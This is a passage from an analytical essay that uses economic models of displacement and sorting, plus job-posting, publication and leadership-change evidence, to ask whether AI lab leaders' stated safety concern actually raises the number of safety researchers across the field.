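Refilling also makes it harder to tell whose beliefs created which posts. In the last row the field gains 18 people, but Ash's leader created only ten of their posts. The other eight have jobs because Birch wanted to keep a team of 30 after eight of its members moved to Ash. The leader effect at Ash is therefore ten posts, while the total effect of its leader's worry is 18 researchers. If Ash would have turned the eight movers away under an indifferent leader, its leader created 18 posts. The field's gain would still be 18 if Birch refilled its posts and ten if it didn't.

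The total gain in safety researchers also depends on where Birch finds its replacements. If it hires them from a third lab, Cedar, then Birch is back to 30 and the gap with Ash is 18, the same as if Birch had filled every vacancy from outside the labs. But Cedar is eight people short, and the three labs together have gained only ten. If Birch hires from universities and non-profits that already study AI safety, the labs gain 18 safety researchers but the wider field gains only ten.

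### From two labs to many

The same reasoning works for any number of labs. Let H be a lab's safety headcount and B its leader's professed concern, measured on a numerical scale (which nobody has yet agreed on). Then a simple model is:

H = a + βB + σ(B − average B)

Here a is the safety headcount, before any sorting, of a lab whose leader professes no concern. Each unit of concern leads a lab to add β researchers from outside the group of labs. A lab also gains σ researchers from its rivals for each unit by which its leader's concern exceeds the average, and loses σ to them for each unit below it. These gains and losses sum to zero across the labs.

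Suppose there are five labs, with a = 30, β = 5 and σ = 10, and the average level of concern is 2.

| Leader's concern | Headcount without sorting | Gain or loss from sorting | Headcount with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| 1 | 35 | −10 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | +10 | 55 |
| 4 | 50 | +20 | 70 |

The total is 200 with or without sorting. But with sorting, each extra unit of concern goes with 15 more safety researchers instead of five. The algebra gives the same result, because the average is the same number for every lab and so becomes part of the constant:

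H = (a − σ × average B) + (β + σ)B

The slope across labs is β + σ, but if all five leaders became one unit more worried, each lab would gain only β safety researchers, for a total of 25. Researchers would have no new reason to switch labs, because average concern would rise by as much as each leader's. Someone who mistook the slope for the effect of concern would predict a gain of 75.

Economists call this the missing intercept problem. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides, works through the same algebra for government spending. Comparing regions shows how high-spending regions do relative to low-spending ones. It doesn't show what national spending does to all regions at once, because that changes the intercept of the fitted line and not its slope. In the slides' most extreme case, spending has no effect on the regions that receive most of it and harms the others,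 yet the comparison still finds a positive correlation between spending and output.

If only one of the five leaders becomes more worried, by one unit, the average rises by a fifth of a unit, and that leader's lab gains β + σ(1 − 1/5), or 13 people. Each of the other four labs loses σ/5, or two people, although their leaders' views have not changed. The first lab therefore gains 15 researchers relative to each rival, while the field as a whole gains five.

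With n labs, the lab with the newly worried leader gains β + σ(1 − 1/n) and each rival loses σ/n. When there are many labs, each rival's loss can go unnoticed, even though the total is close to σ. The loss is easy to see when there are only two labs. In the Ash and Birch example, if Birch leaves its vacancies unfilled, n = 2, β = 10 and σ = 16.

The model assumes that sorting only moves safety researchers within a fixed pool and that labs don't replace the ones they lose. If the four rivals replaced half of their losses from outside the pool, each would shrink by one person instead of two, and the total would rise by nine instead of five. The model also assumes that all rivals lose equally, whereas researchers probably leave some labs much more readily than others.

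A leader's warnings could also enlarge the pool of alignment researchers. Some students who read Amodei's essays may train in alignment and then take a job at Google DeepMind. Suppose that one leader's extra unit of concern brings ten newcomers into the field, who spread evenly over the five labs. Each rival gains two people, which cancels its loss, and the worried leader's lab gains 15. The gap is still 15, but the total has now also risen by 15, so the comparison across labs gives the right answer, though only by coincidence. With more than ten newcomers, the comparison would understate the leader's effect on the field.

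### How large displacement can be

Economists have measured this kind of displacement in other fields. The closest parallel is the competition between American states for research and development (R&D). By 2006, 32 states offered companies a tax credit for R&D. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* used data from 1981 to 2004 to estimate how much the credits increased R&D and how much of the increase came from other states. Raising a state's effective credit by one percentage point increased R&D there by about 3% in the long run, but "nearly all" of the increase came from other states. A 1% fall in the cost of R&D in a state raised the amount done there by about 2.5%, while a 1% fall in the cost in other states lowered it by about 2.5%.

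If labs behaved like this, σ would be large and β close to zero, and a leader who became more worried would gain researchers almost entirely by drawing them away from rivals. But Wilson's estimate of the net national effect is imprecise enough that a sizeable national gain is within its margin of error. Also, a company cares which state its research is done in only because of the costs, while a lab that loses a safety team may badly want to replace it.

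Wilson inferred displacement from states' tax changes. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured it with an experiment on job-seekers in France. The government was paying private agencies to coach graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Coaching might help people fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed vacant, or it might help them beat other applicants to the same jobs. An ordinary trial cannot distinguish between these effects, because the uncoached people in its comparison group are the ones who would lose those jobs.

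The researchers therefore randomised twice. They first assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible job-seekers who would be offered coaching: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Then they randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. The areas with no offers showed how job-seekers did when none of their competitors had a coach.

After eight months, job-seekers offered coaching were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than neighbours who weren't offered it. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job-seekers in the areas without coaching, so most of the gap came from the neighbours doing worse.

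Only about a third of the people with an offer took it up, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. Their figures match the different questions about a leader's beliefs:

| Question about coaching | Result per 1,000 people coached | Equivalent for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| How much better did they do than their neighbours? | 57 more had long-term jobs | Gap with rival labs |
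| How much better did they do than they would have without coaching? | 36 more had long-term jobs | The lab's own gain |
| How many more people had jobs altogether? | 12 fewer (36 found jobs, 48 others lost out) | Gain to the field |

The 48 who lost out were spread among about 2,300 uncoached job-seekers in the same areas. Each uncoached job-seeker was only slightly less likely to find work, but they outnumbered coached job-seekers by more than two to one. A lab's gain could likewise come from small losses at many rivals.

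The evidence for displacement is weaker than these figures suggest. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the net loss of 12 jobs could easily be zero or a small gain. Displacement should have been worse where more people were offered coaching, but the researchers could not detect this in the full sample. They found clear displacement among men but not among women, and had no solid explanation for the difference. After a year, the people who had been offered coaching had no advantage left.

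Displacement was much worse where jobs were scarce. In depressed areas during the recession, the uncoached neighbours were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job. Crépon and colleagues explain this with a model in which employers don't create enough new jobs to absorb everyone who searches harder. If the number of jobs were fixed, each person helped by coaching would take a job from someone else. The French job-seekers were competing for jobs, whereas the sorting explanation assumes that labs compete for researchers. How much sorting changes headcounts therefore depends on whether jobs or researchers are scarce.

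### When posts or candidates run out

A lab's safety headcount is the number of safety research posts it has or the number of qualified researchers willing to work there, whichever is smaller.

In each case below, ten candidates switch their preference from Birch to Ash. Each candidate will work at only one of the two labs, and those without a post do no safety research.

| What limits hiring | Posts (Ash, Birch) | Willing candidates before | Willing candidates after | Safety staff before | Safety staff after |
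|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at both labs | 40, 20 | 100, 50 | 110, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
| Candidates at both labs | 60, 60 | 40, 40 | 50, 30 | 40, 40 | 50, 30 |
| Candidates at Ash, posts at Birch | 60, 30 | 40, 50 | 50, 40 | 40, 30 | 50, 30 |
| Posts at Ash, candidates at Birch | 40, 60 | 50, 30 | 60, 20 | 40, 30 | 40, 20 |

All four cases end with a gap of 20. When posts are the limit at both labs, sorting doesn't affect the gap, which exists because Ash funds twice as many posts. Sorting changes only who fills them, since Ash can choose its 40 people from 110 candidates instead of 100. When candidates are the limit at both labs, the whole gap comes from sorting and the total stays the same.

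In the third case sorting helps the field. The total rises by ten because Ash fills its vacancies and Birch fills its empty places from a queue of candidates. In the last case the total falls by ten because Ash has no room for the researchers drawn by its leader's reputation, and they would rather do something else than work at Birch. Ash gains nobody but moves further ahead of Birch, as in the extreme example about government spending.

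AI safety seems to be short of senior researchers but to have plenty of junior ones. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a training programme for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, non-profits and other organisations. Technical organisations struggled to grow mainly because they lacked experienced people who could supervise others, even where there was money to hire. Some larger organisations had enough capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

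*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material on hiring published up to April 2026, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a research fellowship in 2026, even though many of these junior programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That is several times the roughly 600 people who worked in technical safety research in 2025, according to the field-size estimate. Many of the new fellows will stay in the field if they can find work. Among people who completed MATS before 2025, 80% went on to work on AI safety, though less prestigious programmes probably do worse, according to the review.

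The assumption of a fixed pool therefore fits junior researchers poorly. If a junior researcher leaves Birch for Ash, Birch has hundreds of applicants to choose from, so if the post stays empty, Birch probably decided not to fill it. Labs can refill some other safety jobs from their own staff. MATS Research found that frontier companies rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety measures into products, so a company may not need to hire from outside when one of those engineers leaves.

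The assumption is much better for senior researchers, at least over a year or two, because nobody can train one quickly. A senior researcher's move may also change the staffing gap between two labs by more than two people. Suppose each senior researcher can supervise three juniors. When one moves from Birch to Ash, Ash can take on three more juniors, and Birch eventually has to let three go or leave their posts empty. Ash's team grows by four and Birch's shrinks by four, so the move widens the gap by eight without changing the total.

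Over time, sorting can change headcounts even at labs where the number of funded posts seems to limit hiring, because a leader who expects excellent applicants may fund more posts.

### What the 2024 departures did to the gap

Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 people working on long-term AGI risks had left OpenAI by August 2024. Not counting replacements, each departure widened the staffing gap between OpenAI and Anthropic by one person, or by two if the person joined Anthropic. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, so the gap widened by about 16 if they were the only ones and by about 28 if all 14 did.

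If m was as low as two, nearly all the widening came from OpenAI's losses. The departures would have added two people to Anthropic's safety staff and taken 14 from OpenAI's, a combined loss of 12. In the example of Ash and Birch, by contrast, the total cannot fall because everyone who leaves one lab joins the other. Anyone who compared the two labs before and after the departures, and attributed the change to Amodei's beliefs, would credit him with 16 safety researchers when Anthropic had gained only two.

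The gap widens less if OpenAI hires replacements. If OpenAI replaced a fraction r of the 14 who left, and m of the 14 went to Anthropic, the gap widened by 14(1 − r) + m. For example, it widened by nine if OpenAI replaced half of them and two went to Anthropic. The value of r is unknown because Kokotajlo did not count new hires.

The change in the gap also depends on how many safety researchers Anthropic could hire. If it had a fixed number of safety posts in 2024, the arrivals from OpenAI took places that would have gone to other people, and the gap widened by only 14. But Leike went to Anthropic to lead a team, and if the lab was short of people who could do that, his arrival may have allowed it to hire several more researchers.

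The 14 may also include the two researchers OpenAI dismissed, in which case sorting widened the gap by at most 12 + m. Goldman also points out that OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models, whom the estimate leaves out. Counting them would not change the number who left, but the loss would be a much smaller fraction of OpenAI's safety staff than the "nearly half" in the headlines.

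### Why safety share behaves differently

Sorting has a less predictable effect on safety share than on headcount. Suppose Ash and Birch each start with 1,000 employees, of whom 30 (3%) are safety researchers. Ash's safety staff then rises to 48 and Birch's falls to 22. If the labs stay about the same size, their safety shares are about 4.8% and 2.2%. But if Ash grows to 4,000 employees and Birch to 1,500, Ash's share is 1.2% and Birch's is about 1.5%, even though Ash has more than twice as many safety researchers.

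Moves between labs of different sizes also change the average share of staff who work on safety, even though the total number of safety researchers stays the same. If ten safety researchers leave a lab of 1,000 people for one of 5,000, the smaller lab's share falls by about one percentage point, while the larger lab's rises by only 0.2 points, so the average of the two shares falls.

A fast-growing lab can't maintain the share of its staff working on safety for long by hiring researchers from rivals, because there aren't enough of them. Anthropic's total staff grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026. A safety team of 40 at the start would have had to grow to about 225 to keep the same share. Even hiring all of the roughly 30 people who worked on long-term AGI risks at OpenAI in early 2024 would have supplied only a small part of that growth. The rest would have had to come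 from outside the labs or from other kinds of work within them.

Growth itself may be partly a result of sorting, since a leader's reputation can attract engineers and salespeople as well as safety researchers. Suppose Ash and Birch each start again with 1,000 employees, 30 of them in safety. Ash's leader then attracts 400 people from Birch, including eight safety researchers. Ash now has 38 safety researchers among 1,400 staff, or 2.7%, and Birch has 22 among 600, or 3.7%. The two labs still have 60 safety researchers between them, but comparing headcounts would exaggerate what the leader's worry had done for safety research, while comparing shares would suggest that the worry had reduced it.

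## How to tell sorting from leaders' own decisions

To separate sorting from the effect of leaders' own decisions, an outsider has to find something that only leaders or only researchers control, or a time when only one group changes.

### Posts advertised and posts filled

A lab decides how many safety posts to advertise, but it can fill them only if researchers accept. If leaders' beliefs explain the staffing gap between two labs, the more worried lab should advertise more safety posts, and both labs should find their posts about equally easy to fill. If sorting explains the gap, the labs should advertise similar numbers, and the less worried lab should fill fewer posts, take longer to fill them or have to pay more.

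Counting openings on a single day can make the wrong lab seem keener on safety. Suppose Ash creates ten safety posts a month and fills each in two months, while Birch creates five a month and takes six months to fill each. At any time Ash has 20 openings and Birch has 30. Birch has more openings, despite creating half as many posts, because its adverts stay up longer. Avoiding this mistake requires the dates when each advert appeared and disappeared.

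Those dates exist for two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of their job postings. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed openings from early March 2026 for Epoch and found that research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They did not publish a separate share for safety, but the share for safety research must be smaller than these figures. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, so it had about 700 openings, of which roughly 50 were in research.

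Counts that mention safety use much broader definitions. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous website that classified postings in May 2026, lists 58 trust-and-safety openings at OpenAI. Its other figures imply a total of about 670 openings, so trust and safety made up about 9%, a larger share than all research jobs had two months earlier. Many of the 58 jobs were therefore probably outside research. The site attributes them to the requirements of government contracts rather than to OpenAI's mission, but a count of adverts cannot show why a company placed them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has listed 28 open roles in safety, policy and security at OpenAI and 28 at Google DeepMind. The equal counts are weak evidence about the two labs, because the non-profit's staff choose which jobs to list.

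The missing comparison of safety's share of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI over time would take little work. A newsletter writer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, analyse three labs' career pages over a holiday for *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*. Someone could analyse Epoch's archive the same way, using a stated definition of safety, and record how long each advert stayed up.

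Job adverts would still be an imperfect measure of leaders' decisions. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. An advert can disappear because the lab filled the post or cancelled it, and labs recruit some senior people without advertising. A lab that expects excellent applicants may also create posts for them, so even the number of adverts partly reflects researchers' preferences.

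Older job postings could help show how many of the people who left OpenAI it replaced after 2024. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers safety and security jobs posted on 80,000 Hours' board between March 2023 and March 2026. It focuses on the skills employers wanted, but the postings might also show whether OpenAI advertised for replacements.

### Computing power and authority

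A lab's managers decide how to divide its computing power, regardless of what researchers think of the leader. Suppose Ash has 60 safety researchers and Birch has 20, and the labs have equal amounts of computing power. If the gap in staffing comes only from sorting and both leaders value safety equally, both labs might give safety 2% of their computing power. Each safety researcher at Ash would then have a third as much as one at Birch. If Ash's leader cares more about safety, Ash should give it a larger share, and at 6% its safety researchers would have as much each as Birch's. A lab with many safety researchers but little computing power for each therefore looks more like one that gained staff through sorting than one with a worried leader.

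Labs' total spending is fairly well known, but no lab is known to publish how much its safety researchers actually use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so each percentage point set aside for safety would have been worth about $100 million that quarter. The Superalignment team's experience shows that a promised share is a poor substitute for figures on actual use. The evidence on Google DeepMind is second-hand. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows there seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

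Researchers can affect budgets too. Sutskever apparently secured chips that his team could not get without him, so a lab that attracts influential safety researchers may end up giving them more resources, even if its chief executive is indifferent.

Leaders also decide whether safety staff can stop a release. If sorting alone explains staffing, a lab could have many safety researchers with no more power than the few at its rival. If leaders' beliefs also matter, a worried leader should give safety staff more say, however many there are. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its safety tests, so the known cases don't show whether safety staff have more power at one lab than the other. A fairer comparison would record what safety staff recommended before every release and what the lab then did. Even that could mislead, since a lab that never overrules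 its safety staff may employ people who rarely object.

### What the labs publish

If a leader's worry makes a lab do more safety research, safety should make up more of what the lab publishes. If researchers are instead sorting between labs, safety publications should increase at the lab they join and decrease at the one they leave.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measured this for three labs. The author collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author then used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. After rounding the safety probability to a yes or a no, the author fitted a curve for each lab showing how likely its publications were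 to be about safety over time.

Safety's share of output rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. Neither sorting nor leaders' own decisions would predict a fall at Anthropic, which was attracting staff from its rivals and whose leader was becoming better known for his warnings. Growth in Anthropic's product business could hide both effects in this measure, as it can in safety's share of staff.

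The fall may also be an artefact of where Anthropic publishes. It puts much of its alignment work on a separate blog, which the study did not include, so some safety research may have moved there rather than stopped. Another possibility, raised in the study, is that Anthropic's product teams had begun to post more.

The author warns mainly about comparisons between labs, because the study counts every item equally. A paper in an index is very different from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. The author thinks Google DeepMind's index reflects how its researchers spend their time more accurately than the other two labs' blogs do. A lab's trend is therefore more informative than its rank, if its publishing habits stay the same.

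Checking who signed a lab's safety papers could be more informative than checking the papers' topics. Suppose 40 people sign Ash's safety papers in one year, and 30 of them had published safety research before they joined. Most of the 30 would probably be doing such work somewhere even if Ash's leader were indifferent, while the other ten are more likely to be doing it because of the leader's decisions. The method would wrongly attribute a student's presence to sorting if the student had written one safety paper just to get a job at Ash. It would also miss people whose work the lab keeps secret. But it needs only public records, and it would give a rough upper limit on how many of Ash's published safety researchers came through sorting.

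### When a leader changes

A more direct test is to change the leader and see what happens to safety staffing. Economists have tried something similar with ordinary companies. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms, for three years or more at each. They modelled a firm's policy in a given year, such as its spending on research, in roughly this way:

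policy = the firm's usual level + that year's general level + the manager's own effect

Bertrand and Schoar compared each firm's spending with its own usual level, because drug companies always spend more on research than supermarkets. If spending rose above that level when a manager arrived at one firm, and was also unusually high during the same manager's years at another, they attributed the pattern to the manager. They found such patterns in investment, takeovers, borrowing and research spending, among other things.

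Firms do not choose managers at random, as Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged. A board that has already decided to cut research may look for a chief executive known for cutting it, and the cuts would then have happened under anyone the board was willing to appoint. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Fee, Hadlock and Pierce separated chief executives' departures that had nothing to do with a firm's plans, such as deaths and ordinary retirements, from the rest. Firms' policies changed more than usual only after the other departures, when the board may have wanted a change. A change of policy after a change of leader is therefore not enough to show that the leader's beliefs caused it, though chief executives could still matter, because a board may pick someone for what that person will do.

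Nobody has been the permanent chief executive of more than one of the five labs, so Bertrand and Schoar's method does not apply directly. Altman's sudden dismissal in 2023 lasted only days. The best available case is Google DeepMind, where Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026. Hassabis, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, became the lab's chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, writes that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and would report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

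If Google maintained its safety posts because of Hassabis's beliefs, it should now advertise fewer of them and leave vacancies unfilled. If safety researchers joined Google to work for Hassabis, they should leave faster than other technical staff while Google keeps trying to replace them.

Actual control of the lab may have changed little, or may have changed earlier. Peers writes in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. In his note to staff, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis says the Gemini models had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". He says he will continue to advise them. He also praises Kavukcuoglu for championing the lab's mission from the start, so the two may not differ much in outlook.

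Fee and colleagues' objection also applies here, because if safety staffing falls, Google's hurry to catch up could explain both the fall and the new leader. Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate its work, and Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes a lab whose next flagship model had missed three release dates. Hassabis gave a different reason for the change of leader. He said he wanted time to help AGI go well for humanity, which would make the change a sign of more concern about AI rather than less.

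Safety researchers also had other reasons to leave. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, who had worked on the lab's safety team for more than two years, resigned over that deal in June, while Hassabis was still chief executive. Jeff Dean's departure became public on the same day as the leadership change. The lab's ratio of arrivals to departures had been declining since 2023, so a further decline would not be enough to show that the leadership change caused it.

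Google has already planned one large change to its safety headcount. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), it planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some members asked to join research teams that would stay in the lab, and Google refused.

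A count that includes this team would show Google DeepMind losing 90 safety staff in a month, more than twice the total of 40 in the 2025 field estimate. Sorting can't explain the loss, because the staff who tried to choose their employer didn't get the one they wanted. But Google didn't abolish the posts either. The change may be in the team's authority, since members feared losing access to the work of Gemini's developers. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models.

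Google often reorganises its responsible-AI teams, so the 2026 move may not have resulted from Hassabis's reduced role. In April 2024, for example, it moved other such teams into the lab "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). We don't know who decided on the 2026 move, or when, so we can't tell whether Hassabis would have prevented it.

The change at Google DeepMind will be easiest to interpret if safety staffing holds steady. Most of the other pressures on the lab would reduce it, so if Google keeps advertising as many safety posts and filling them as quickly as before, having Hassabis as chief executive probably had little effect on staffing numbers. A fall would have too many possible causes to attribute to the change. Someone would need to start saving the lab's job adverts to track this, because Epoch's daily archive covers only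 Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Following researchers between labs

Another method follows workers instead of leaders. In *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (1999), John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis used records of more than a million French workers to ask why some firms pay more than others. Their model splits a worker's pay into a part that the worker takes from job to job, a part that everyone at the same firm receives, and a remainder. (It uses the logarithm of pay, so the parts work like percentages.)

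Researchers can separate a firm's effect on pay from sorting by looking at people who change firms. If workers' pay typically rises 10% when they move from Birch to Ash and falls 10% when they move back, Ash pays 10% more for the same person. If Ash's staff earn more than Birch's but nobody's pay changes when they move, the difference comes from sorting, because Ash employs people who would earn more anywhere.

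The same logic applies to the kind of work people do. If sorting alone explains the gap between labs, people who move should keep doing the same kind of work, while under the leader effect more of them should work on safety after joining the worried lab. Suppose 100 technical staff move from Birch to Ash, and ten of them did safety work at Birch. If only those ten do safety work at Ash, Ash has just attracted people who would do it at either lab. If those ten and 15 others do it, that suggests Ash has safety posts that Birch lacks.

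The firms that track careers through public profiles could attempt this from job titles, but nobody appears to have done so for the labs. The results would be imprecise because so few safety researchers move. Suppose the change in pay when a person moves typically differs from the average by about 30 percentage points. With nine moves, the estimated difference between two labs would typically be off by about 10 points (30 divided by the square root of nine). Detecting a gap of 4%, like the one at Sweden's best-rated firm, would require reducing that error to about two points, which would take about 225 moves.

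Small samples make the model's estimates less precise and also tend to hide sorting. If nine lucky movers make Ash's pay seem 10% more generous than it is, the model's rating of Ash's staff must be 10% too low, because the two parts have to add up to what the staff earn. Such errors make firms look more different than they are and make good workers seem less concentrated in high-paying firms.

Even with a larger sample, the model would still assume that a firm's part is the same for everyone and that people don't choose jobs based on personal fit. But mission match is a matter of personal fit. In the earlier example, Ines and Tomas each work at an effort of 0.45 at the lab whose mission matches their own and 0.35 at the other. If only Ines moves, from Birch to Ash, her effort rises by 0.1 and Ash looks like the better lab. If only Tomas moves, from Ash to Birch, Birch looks better by the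 same amount. If both move, the labs look identical, although each researcher now works harder than before.

The comparison also covers only five labs, which differ in age, size, ownership and products as well as in their leaders' beliefs. Even with perfect estimates, dropping xAI alone could change the conclusion.

### Offers made, accepted and refused

Records of labs' job offers would be the most informative. Each lab presumably keeps its own, and together they would show both what the labs wanted and what researchers chose. But an acceptance rate alone would not be enough. Suppose Ash hires 40 safety researchers in a year and Birch hires 20. Birch could have ended up with 20 in two ways.

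| | Ash | Birch, with many posts | Birch, with few posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety posts to fill | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Offers made | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Offers accepted | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Posts left empty | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Researchers accept 80% of Ash's offers and half of Birch's in both histories. In one, Birch wanted as many safety researchers as Ash, and refusals explain the entire gap in safety staffing. In the other, Birch made a second offer whenever someone refused the first and hired as many people as it wanted, so the gap exists only because it created half as many posts as Ash. Telling the two histories apart requires a record of which post each offer was for and whether anyone eventually filled it.

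A useful dataset would therefore have one row per offer, giving the lab, the post, the date, the type of work, the level, the salary and shares, and the outcome. It should also give the candidate's previous employer and whether they had done safety work before. These would show how many of Ash's recruits came from rivals and how many were new to the field. Researchers need both numbers to estimate how much of a gap between labs is a gain for safety research as a whole. The dataset should cover applications too, because a researcher who would never consider Birch won't appear among the people who turned down its offers.

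Dates on job offers would let researchers study the effects of particular events. If safety candidates began to refuse OpenAI's offers more often after it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, while engineers accepted as often as before, the firings would be a likely reason. Researchers could use the same comparison to test whether a leader's speech about extinction affects recruits.

Candidates with offers from two labs are especially useful evidence, because their choices show what the same person would give up, as in Stern's study of biologists. Their stated reasons are less reliable. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* that Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why. He said that after this has happened five times, the other company "gets really sick of it". A rival's records may therefore contain explanations that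 recruits gave at their new employer's request.

Asking new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down also makes it harder to separate sorting from leaders' decisions. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (2026), Amodei says that this peer pressure has helped to influence other companies. If refusals persuade an indifferent leader to create safety posts, researchers' choices have led to posts at the lab they rejected. The gap in safety posts between the labs would shrink while the total number grew, so the row for each post should record when the lab created it.

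Labs probably couldn't swap these records directly, because rivals that exchange details of pay risk breaking competition law. They could instead give the records to a university or a government institute, which would publish only totals. The totals would be much less useful if only some labs took part, since a lab has an obvious reason to volunteer if it wins most of its candidates and to decline if it loses most of them to a rival.

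Outsiders could build a smaller version without the labs' help by asking people who finish research programmes such as MATS to report every offer they receive. Even a small group could reveal a strong preference. If 20 researchers had similar offers from Ash and Birch and no preference between them, there would be only about a 2% chance that 15 or more would choose Ash. This survey could not count the posts that Birch never created or never filled, but Epoch's archive of job adverts could supply part of that information for Anthropic and OpenAI.
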